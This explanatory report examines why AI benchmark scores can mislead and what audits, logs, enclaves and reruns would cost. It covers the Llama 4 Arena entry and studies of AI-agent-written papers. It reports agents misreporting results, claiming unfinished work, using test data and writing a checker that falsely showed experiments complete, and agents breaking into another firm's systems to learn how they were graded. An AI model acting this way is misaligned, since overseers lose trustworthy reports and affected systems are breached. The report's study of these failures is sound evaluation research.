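Arena had a better reply about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena pointed out that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

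The two sides are partly measuring different things. Singh and colleagues' simulation lets the versions differ in quality, so some of the gain comes from finding a better model. Arena sees nothing wrong with helping companies find one. The score becomes misleading if the company then releases a different model, or if the chosen version is better only at pleasing the site's voters. Arena's lower estimate is more plausible for the gain from luck alone.

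Arena also said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It planned to label a score "provisional" if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, and to remove the label after 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for instance to three versions at a time. If every score were public, readers could adjust for selection themselves.

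### The Llama 4 entry

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its entry on Chatbot Arena differed from the downloadable model. According to a report from The Verge quoted in Tsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*, Meta had named the entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" and mentioned an "experimental chat version" in its fine print.

The site's operator said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. In the same statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, the operator released the results of more than 2,000 contests for people to examine. It also added the downloadable model to the ranking, where it came below several older models. It ranked 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

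Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions of its models, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI work, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. "We would never do that," he wrote, according to The Decoder.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder, which reported the interview, called this an admission that the published benchmarks were misleading. But LeCun didn't say anyone had invented a score. On this evidence, Meta substituted one model for another and disclosed it poorly. Customers were still misled, because they couldn't download the model that had earned the high ranking.

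### Papers written by AI agents

Outsiders can seldom see what a company did before it announced a score. Research by AI agents is easier to examine, because the people who run the agents can keep every file. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to suggest unpublished follow-ups to 15 of the scientists' own papers. Nine AI agents then each attempted all 15 follow-ups, running the experiments and writing up the results. This produced 135 papers, along with the code and logs.

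OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra served as the judge and compared each paper with its files four times. To pass the integrity check, a paper had to meet every condition in at least three of the four gradings. The agents were given these conditions in advance, including the rule that every number had to match an entry in the logs.

Only 21 papers passed and 114 failed. The failures overlap, so one paper can count in several rows.

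| Problem | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent didn't complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out test data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported results for the method it competes with | 15 |
| The agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 |

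GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents failed on every paper, and would still have failed on every one if passing had required only 90% of the conditions to be met.

These 114 cases may not all be fabrications. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced individual numbers through the agents' files. They labelled 256 numbers, of which 211 were results and the rest were mostly settings. The files didn't support 53 of the results, but 47 of those numbers were in the files and belonged to a different experiment, run or measure. In one paper, a standard deviation from another experiment appeared as an error rate. In another, the reported cost of a quantum computation matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

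The remaining six numbers weren't in the files. Some came from earlier publications, and an agent might have calculated others without saving the result, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues couldn't confirm that any of the six was invented.

This analysis covers only numbers, so it doesn't excuse the papers that described work nobody had done. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions when there had been nine. Such statements are false even if the agent didn't intend to deceive. "Fabrication" is too strong a word for most of the 114 papers, but their conclusions may be just as unreliable as if an agent had invented them.

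The number of failures also depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers under the same conditions but with different software. Claude passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's agents, so GPT-6 Astra's verdict can't be just favouritism towards its own company's models.

### Tracing a number to its source

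Checking whether a number appears somewhere in the files would miss most of these errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that such a search accepted at least 87% of the unsupported numbers. They wrote a program that also checks whether the number comes from the right place:

1. It extracts a number from the paper, together with the words around it.
2. It finds every matching value in the result files, allowing for rounding.
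3. It scores how well the words around the number match the label on each value.
4. It repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers. For 0.4583, these range from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

The program certifies the number only if the labels match well enough and the real number scores higher than all ten false ones. For example, it certified one paper's "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits because the files contained 0.87487 under that name. In another case, the number 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the files, but the program didn't certify it because the closest match was a setting.

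Human checkers agreed with 78 of the program's 85 certifications (92%). But they also traced most of the numbers it had not certified, so a failed check is a reason to look more closely, not evidence of fraud. A language model given the same evidence recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong place.

None of this is possible without the files. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which auditors looked for hidden flaws in the methods of AI-written research. Auditors who saw only the paper were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. With raw records of the work, they were right 81.5% of the time, but still got nearly one case in five wrong.

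### Who holds the grading code

Chatbot Arena's operator could release contests from the Llama 4 dispute because it held the votes itself. If Meta had run the test on its own computers, outsiders would have had to rely on Meta's records. Outsiders also have to rely on whoever controls the program that marks the answers. That person can accept a wrong answer, or change the marking rule after seeing the results, without altering the model's answers.

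A developer can make a score harder to falsify by publishing a hash of the grading code before the test, and an outside body can keep the only copy of the answer key. The tested model may also try to get at the code or the key. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that OpenAI agents which had broken into another company's systems during a test seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. Testers therefore have to protect the grading code and answer key from the model as well as from its developer.

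### What each remedy can catch

Four remedies could make a reported score more trustworthy. The table shows how each would deal with the five failures.

| Failure | Registered plan and raw logs | Reporting standard | Outside rerun | Enclave or proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective choice | Yes, if an outsider counts the runs | Only if the developer admits it | Corrects the score but can't prove selection | Only if every run leaves a public entry |
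| Undisclosed settings | Yes | Shows which settings are missing | Often, because the score changes | Yes, if the signed statement covers them |
| Hidden data | Yes, if the plan fixes the questions | Shows some of the gaps | Yes, if the outsider has all the questions | Yes, if the signed statement covers all the questions |
| Altered outputs | Not if the developer alters them before logging | No | Yes, if the effect is large | Yes |
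| Invention | Not if the developer also invents the logs | No | Yes, if the score is far off | Yes |

### Registered plans and raw logs

Registering a test in advance would work much like filing a protocol under Good Laboratory Practice:

1. Before the test, the developer files a plan with an outside body. It names the model version, questions, harness, settings and marking rule, and says how many runs there will be and how the developer will combine them.
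2. The outside body gives each run a number when it starts.
3. The developer saves every answer in full and publishes a hash of the log the same day.
4. The final report accounts for every numbered run.
5. Someone outside the test team marks the stored answers again.

This would expose the developer that tested 20 versions and announced one. It would also address a problem that Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe in InnovationEval, another evaluation of AI agents. The agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, mentioning the selection only in passing or not at all. Once the evaluator removed selection that the task didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

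Whoever checks the logs has to compare them with the original plan. *Into the Unknown* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched them. It then wrote a checker based on the launch list, and the checker reported that all 41 experiments were complete. A laboratory's quality assurance unit would make the same mistake if it checked a study only against the technician's list of completed work.

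A developer could still run the test secretly before filing the plan, then register a version that it already knows will do well. The outside body could prevent this by keeping the questions secret until after registration. A developer could also invent answers and log them on time. Re-marking those answers would confirm the false score, so catching the invention requires a rerun or a signed computation.

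Few developers appear to register their tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed published scores and included a field for the address of a registered plan, which was empty for every benchmark.

### Reporting standards

Reuel and colleagues surveyed 101,843 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They checked for the settings needed to repeat a test, such as the temperature, which controls the randomness in the model's choice of words, and the maximum length of an answer. At least one such setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For tests of agents, the developer's plan and the limits on the run were always missing.

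For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported a score. The outsiders' reports included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' reports included none. Some developers may have stated their settings in documents that the survey's software didn't collect, so these figures measure how easily a reader can find the settings, not necessarily whether anyone wrote them down.

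Evaluation Cards uses a common format to show who reported a score, which settings are missing, and whether other reports disagree. STREAM, an earlier format, covers part of what a report should contain but not the records of individual runs.

*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells outside evaluators how to run tests. If they need to try several prompts to find out what a model can do, they should record what they changed in each attempt, why, and how it affected the results. If an AI model marks the answers, they should compare its marks with human ones on a representative sample. The guide covers automated tests that use existing benchmarks, but not tests of agents or the interpretation of results.

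A record of each attempt would help readers tell necessary adjustments from a search for the most flattering score. But evaluators write these records themselves, and a dishonest evaluator could leave attempts out. Evaluation Cards collects scores that developers and outsiders have already reported. It doesn't repeat the tests or assign a pass or fail. An invented score with every field filled in would look better than a real score with the temperature setting missing. Reporting standards are useful mainly because they give outsiders the details needed to repeat the test.

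### Reruns by outsiders

Outsiders seldom repeat tests. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Different harnesses and settings can easily produce such gaps, so a gap alone doesn't show that a report was dishonest.

A rerun is good at exposing large differences, as the Llama 4 case showed, but much worse at detecting selection, where only the best of several runs is reported. Suppose a model's true accuracy on the 1,000 solvent questions is 80%. The standard error of one run is at most about 1.3 points, so the best of 20 runs would score around 82.4%. If an outsider repeats the test and gets 80%, the 2.4-point gap is not grounds for an accusation, because two honest runs can differ by up to 3.5 points.

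More reruns would give a better estimate of the model's accuracy, but they wouldn't show how the developer got 82.4%, because about one honest run in 30 scores that high by chance. Customers may not care, since they now have the correct figure, but an inspector who wants to know whether the developer cheated needs the list of runs. If the developer had invented a score of 95%, a single rerun would show that something was badly wrong.

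Reruns also fail for reasons unrelated to false results. SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, tried to reproduce papers selected for talks at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), it completed 105 reruns and reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight papers. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, also reports eight papers, but out of 92 that had at least five claims to check.

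AI agents attempted the reproductions. 程 stresses that a failed reproduction is very different from fraud. Some papers had missing files or relied on software that no longer worked. Four depended on models that had gone offline, so nobody could repeat them. A few of the discrepancies were more serious. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%. Another included a table of results from a judge model that was missing from the published code.

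An outsider who tests a commercial model can't always be sure that it is the same version that got the reported score. Leech and colleagues cite a study of 63 commercial AI services in which the performance of more than 60% changed substantially over time. If a rerun gives a lower score, the developer can blame an update. The outsider could rule that out only if the developer had kept the original version or published a hash of it.

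### Running the test in an enclave

A developer could run the whole test inside a secure enclave, the protected part of a chip described earlier. The enclave would load the model, questions, harness and marking program, run the test, and sign a statement containing the score and a hash of each component. Anyone who trusted the chip could then accept the score without rerunning the test. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip as well.

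Of the four remedies, only this one would reliably catch small alterations. A developer couldn't correct ten of the model's answers before marking, because the marking program would receive them directly from the model. This remedy would also have exposed the Llama 4 substitution, because the experimental model's hash wouldn't have matched that of the model people could download.

However, a developer could run the test in the enclave 20 times and publish only the best signed statement. To prevent this, the enclave would have to add an entry to a public log before each run, and the outside body would have to ask about any entry without a published result. The developer could still practice on the questions outside the enclave unless they stayed secret until the official run.

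A signed statement also does not show whether the test is any good. SWE-bench Verified rejected correct fixes, and running it inside an enclave would not have changed that. Similarly, a model built by data forging would have passed its audit with a valid proof.

Tests of agents are harder to keep entirely on the chip. An agent may need a web browser, and an AI judge may run on another company's computers, so part of the test would happen where the chip can't attest to it. Proofs don't require trusting a chip, but they are too slow for long tasks. At the speed of Liang and colleagues' system, a coding task that used 500,000 tokens on a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 36 hours to prove.

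Customers who use a model over the internet never see its weights, so the developer could test one model in the enclave and serve them a cheaper one. To rule this out, the service would also have to run in an enclave and regularly sign a statement that it was using the model with the published hash.

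## What each approach costs and who pays

A developer that served its model from an enclave to prove which version customers were getting would probably pass the extra cost on to them. Developers have published very little about what such safeguards cost. The best figures on the cost of checking records come from clinical trials, which test drugs in patients under rules called Good Clinical Practice.

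### Checking records in clinical trials

During a clinical trial, hospital staff copy data from patients' records onto forms for the sponsor, usually a drug company. The sponsor sends monitors to compare the forms with the records, which is called source data verification. The monitors also check other things, such as whether patients consented. These visits became standard in company trials in the 1990s, after several prominent frauds, according to *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*.

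Estimates of how much of a clinical trial's budget goes to on-site monitoring vary widely. *Key cost drivers of pharmaceutical clinical trials in the United States* (2016) puts site monitoring at 9% to 14% of spending, excluding sponsors' own monitoring costs. *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) cites a figure of up to 25% for on-site monitoring, from a survey of drug companies in Sweden. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* cites estimates of 25% to 40% for source data verification alone, and says that verification takes 46% of monitors' time on site. If costs are proportional to time, those figures imply that on-site monitoring takes 54% to 87% of a trial's budget, which is hard to believe. A share between a tenth and a quarter is more plausible.

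This checking changes little data. Sheetz and colleagues analysed 1,168 clinical trials and found that 3.7% of the data changed after hospitals first entered them. In the median trial, source data verification led to corrections in 1.1% of the data. The researchers worked for drug companies, which would like to spend less on monitoring, and for Medidata, which sells trial software.

*Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 11 treatments that began during the COVID-19 pandemic, when monitors couldn't visit hospitals. Staff filled in a short daily checklist for each patient instead, and some hospitals later transferred laboratory results automatically. After the trial had stopped testing all 11 treatments, a government funder asked for traditional checks, so monitors compared 340,532 data fields with the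 medical records. They found errors in 1,234 fields, or 0.36%. The work took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, or $18 per field and $4,862 per error. It changed the recovery dates of nine patients and added two previously unrecorded medical problems, but it didn't change the conclusions about any treatment.

Abbasi and colleagues were evaluating their own method, and this trial was an easy case because ten of the 11 treatments had shown too little benefit to continue, so a few wrong dates were unlikely to change the conclusions. Visits may also be better at finding omissions than these correction rates suggest. In the median trial that Sheetz and colleagues examined, hospitals entered 7.5% of adverse events (medical problems during the trial) within a day of a monitor's check, and 11.8% within a week. Hospitals would have entered some of these anyway, but a monitor reading the medical record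 can spot an event missing from the form, which is the same kind of omission as an AI developer's unreported test run.

### Why regulators moved to risk-based monitoring

Companies typically visited each hospital every four to eight weeks, partly because they believed FDA preferred frequent visits and complete verification, though its regulations had never prescribed a method. FDA's *Oversight of Clinical Investigations* (2013) encouraged companies to concentrate on the most important data and procedures, and to have statisticians examine the data from all hospitals together. It cited research suggesting that such central checks may expose fabrication more readily than visits do. In one trial, central checks could have found over 90% of the problems that visits found.

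Central checks can also be much cheaper. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* estimates that confirming the survival data of 533 patients through hospital visits would have cost £21,412, compared with about £2,023 using national death records.

Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) tested the new approach by randomly assigning 213 trial sites to extensive visits or to fewer visits based on risk (*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*). Independent auditors then checked patients' files for serious breaches of the rules. The risk-based approach used less than half the resources and met the study's standard for being no worse than extensive visits. But neither approach worked well, because the auditors found at least one serious breach for 996 of 1,618 patients (62%). The researchers partly blamed needlessly complicated requirements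 in the trial plans.

International rules have gradually allowed more central monitoring. The 1996 guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators agree common standards, accepted central monitoring alone only in exceptional cases. Under ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026), whose main text regulators adopted in January 2025, sponsors decide how much to monitor according to the risks. They may verify a sample of the data and use central monitoring alone. Monitors should also look for data that vary too little, like Mid-Link's animal weights. The guideline took effect in the EU in July 2025, according to ACRP's *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)* (2025), and FDA (2025) published it that September as nonbinding guidance.

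AI developers could avoid much of the work that makes clinical trial monitoring expensive. Trial monitors spend thousands of hours comparing copies with originals, but if the original is digital, a computer can do this almost for free by comparing hashes. Human inspectors could then spend their time checking what hashes can't show, such as whether the log includes every test run.

Cost figures for GLP are older and rougher. A laboratory president blamed GLP for half the rise in the price of a rat study. If that is correct, the rules accounted for about $85,000 of the $250,000 price, or roughly a third.

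### What AI audits involve

Public prices for AI audits are hard to find, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long audits take at four proposed levels. At the lowest, auditors test one system over a few weeks or months. An audit at the next level lasts several months and adds staff interviews, samples of the training logs and part of the training data. The two highest levels require years of continuous oversight and aren't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at the lower two levels to catch mistakes more often than fraud.

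AVERI, an institute that Brundage set up to promote such audits, was seeking $13 million to pay for 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. That is over $900,000 per person, though it may cover more than one year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of the most advanced models. With so few qualified people, fees could rise when Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028.

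### Hashing and storing a corpus

A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes. A recent processor core with built-in instructions for SHA-256 can hash roughly 1.5 gigabytes per second, so it would need about 11 hours. A core without those instructions might take three or four times as long. At five cents an hour for a rented core, the job costs about a dollar either way. Reading the files could take longer than hashing them, since a single hard disk that delivers 250 megabytes per second would need almost three days. A developer who needs the hashes sooner would split the work across many disks and cores.

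Storage costs far more, at $14,400 a year to keep the 60 terabytes at $20 per terabyte per month. An inspector applying ALCOA+ would also want the documents that the filters removed. If the filters removed 96% of the collection, as Olmo 3's did, and those documents were as long as the rest, they would take up another 1,440 terabytes. Keeping them in slow archive storage at $2 per terabyte per month would cost about $35,000 a year.

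The original web files, with their layout code, would be several times larger. A developer that gets its pages from Common Crawl could save most of this money by recording which archived copy of each page it used, but would then depend on someone else to preserve the evidence.

### Four packages for a mid-sized developer

Suppose a company trains one large model a year on this corpus. It rents 3,500 graphics processors for 60 days at $2 an hour each, which comes to about $10 million. It can choose between hashes and logs alone, hashes and logs with a yearly inspection, hashes and logs with replay of a sample of training updates, and a zero-knowledge proof of the whole run. The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

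- An engineer costs $250,000 a year, or $125 an hour.
- Two engineers need six months to build the hashing and logging software, and one engineer spends half of each year maintaining it.
- Four outside inspectors spend eight weeks at the company each year and charge $300 an hour. The company's engineers spend the same number of hours helping them.
- Replay adds 19% to the running time, the most that Liu and Sharma measured, and adapting their software takes four engineers a year.
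- A full proof takes 1,000 times as much computing as training does.

The last two assumptions are generous, because the figures come from a two-processor test and from LoRA fine-tuning.

| | Hashes and logs | With yearly inspection | With replay | Full proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | $250,000 | $250,000 | $1.25 million | Unknown |
| Each training run | $175,000 | $175,000 | $2.1 million | About $10 billion |
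| Each check | About $1 to hash the corpus again | About $545,000 | Very little | Very little |
| Delay to training | Under a day | Under a day | 11 days | None, but the proof takes 164 years on the same machines |
| What checkers learn | The root, and any documents the company shows them | The data and logs, in confidence | Whether a given passage was in the data | Almost nothing |
| Who pays at first | The developer | The developer, an insurer or a public fund | The developer | The developer |

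The company would spend nearly 2% of its training budget each year on hashes and logs. Adding the inspection would raise that to about 7%, and adding replay instead would raise it to 21%. Inspection would therefore take a smaller share of the budget than site monitoring takes in drug trials. If each question took an hour, writing 2,050 new test questions would cost about $256,000 at the engineers' rate.

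A full proof of the base model is infeasible. But at the speed reported in *VeriLoRA*, proving the LoRA fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens would take 343 hours on one processor and cost less than $700.

A less obvious drawback of replay is that a copyright owner's lawyers could search the tape for their client's work. A developer worried about lawsuits would want to give the tape only to a verifier who had agreed to keep it confidential.

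Inspection looks like the best choice for this company. With hashes and logs alone, it would have good evidence, but nobody would have examined it. Replay catches undeclared training data better than inspection does, but it can't reveal that the company ran a benchmark 20 times and announced the best score. The choice depends on how long an inspection takes. If the inspectors needed six months instead of eight weeks, their visit would cost nearly $1.8 million, almost as much as the extra computing for replay.

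### Small laboratories and open projects

The cost of an inspection depends on the hours people work, and the cost of replay depends on the size of the training run. Excluding set-up costs, the two cost the same for a run of about $2.9 million. For a university group with a $100,000 run, replay would add $19,000, while even a one-week visit by two inspectors would cost $34,000. A company with a $500 million run would pay $95 million for replay and could consider the cost of inspection trivial. Large developers therefore have a financial reason to prefer inspection, while small ones have a financial reason to prefer replay if somebody maintains a free version of the software. Small laboratories' models are also closer in size to those Liu and Sharma used to test replay.

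Brundage and colleagues warn that start-ups unable to manage even a basic audit might not launch a product. The Illinois law avoids this by requiring audits only of developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). But hospitals and banks could still insist on an audit before buying from a small developer.

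Academic trials have faced a similar problem. In *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, monitors who lacked the money to visit more often said they feared missing systematic errors.

An open project such as Olmo 3 publishes its corpus, so outsiders can hash and search the data without hiring anyone to go through confidential files. The project still has to pay to keep the data available, and copyright owners can more easily find grounds for a claim in published data.

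### Empty routines and false assurance

Drug companies kept verifying all their trial data long after regulators had told them it was unnecessary. *Risk-Based Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Barnes, Stansbury and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 6,513 trials under way at the end of 2019, six years after FDA's guidance, and found that only 22% used any part of the risk-based approach. ASPE, a policy office in the US health department, has suggested reminding companies that FDA doesn't require them to verify everything.

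Some people resisted for reasons other than habit. In surveys collected in *Appendix 4*, 73% of monitors who had tried the risk-based approach in 2014, and 81% in 2016, did not believe it improved the data. About 60% were concerned that it might miss departures from the trial plan. The approach could still be worth adopting without improving the data, because it costs half as much.

AI rules could create similar routines. If a law required developers to record a licence for every document, a developer might enter "unknown" for several billion documents and still pass an inspection that checked only for blank fields. The Illinois audit could also become a formality, because a developer that promises very little can easily comply. The audit checks only whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* explains.

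A routine like this can do harm if people trust its result. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* criticises the assumption that trial data verified against the source must be correct. Customers could make the same mistake about a model trained on a signed corpus and stop testing it for backdoors. They would then be less safe than if the corpus had not been signed.

The risk is greater when the developer pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors competing for clients may end up "rubber stamping" their work. They suggest that insurers could pay instead, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. Regulators could also pay auditors from a common fund. There is little evidence on how well these alternatives work, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular one. Illinois already requires large developers to help fund its regulator,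 according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), so a levy for audits would be a fairly small step.

### What bad data cost

Supporters of stricter checks reply that developers already pay for bad data. If the mid-sized company found poison throughout its base model after release, it would have to spend another $10 million and two months on retraining. Once the software exists, hashes, logs and a yearly inspection cost about $720,000 a year, so they would pay for themselves if they cut the chance of retraining in any given year by just over 7 percentage points. Hashes and logs alone would need to cut it by less than 2 points. Nobody knows how often poisoning forces developers to retrain, or how many of those cases better records would prevent, so the reply is reasonable but unproven for poisoning.

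The case is stronger for benchmarks, although repairing one is cheap. At $125 an hour, the 404 hours that Dan and colleagues' engineers spent reviewing SWE-Bench Pro would cost about $50,000. Customers who choose a model because of a misleading score can lose much more. If 100 companies each spent $20,000 switching to a model that turned out to be no better than their old one, they would lose $2 million, almost four times the cost of the yearly inspection. The developer would lose none of that money and might gain from the extra sales. A developer that considers only its own costs will therefore spend too little on checking its scores, unless customers demand checks in their contracts or the law requires them.
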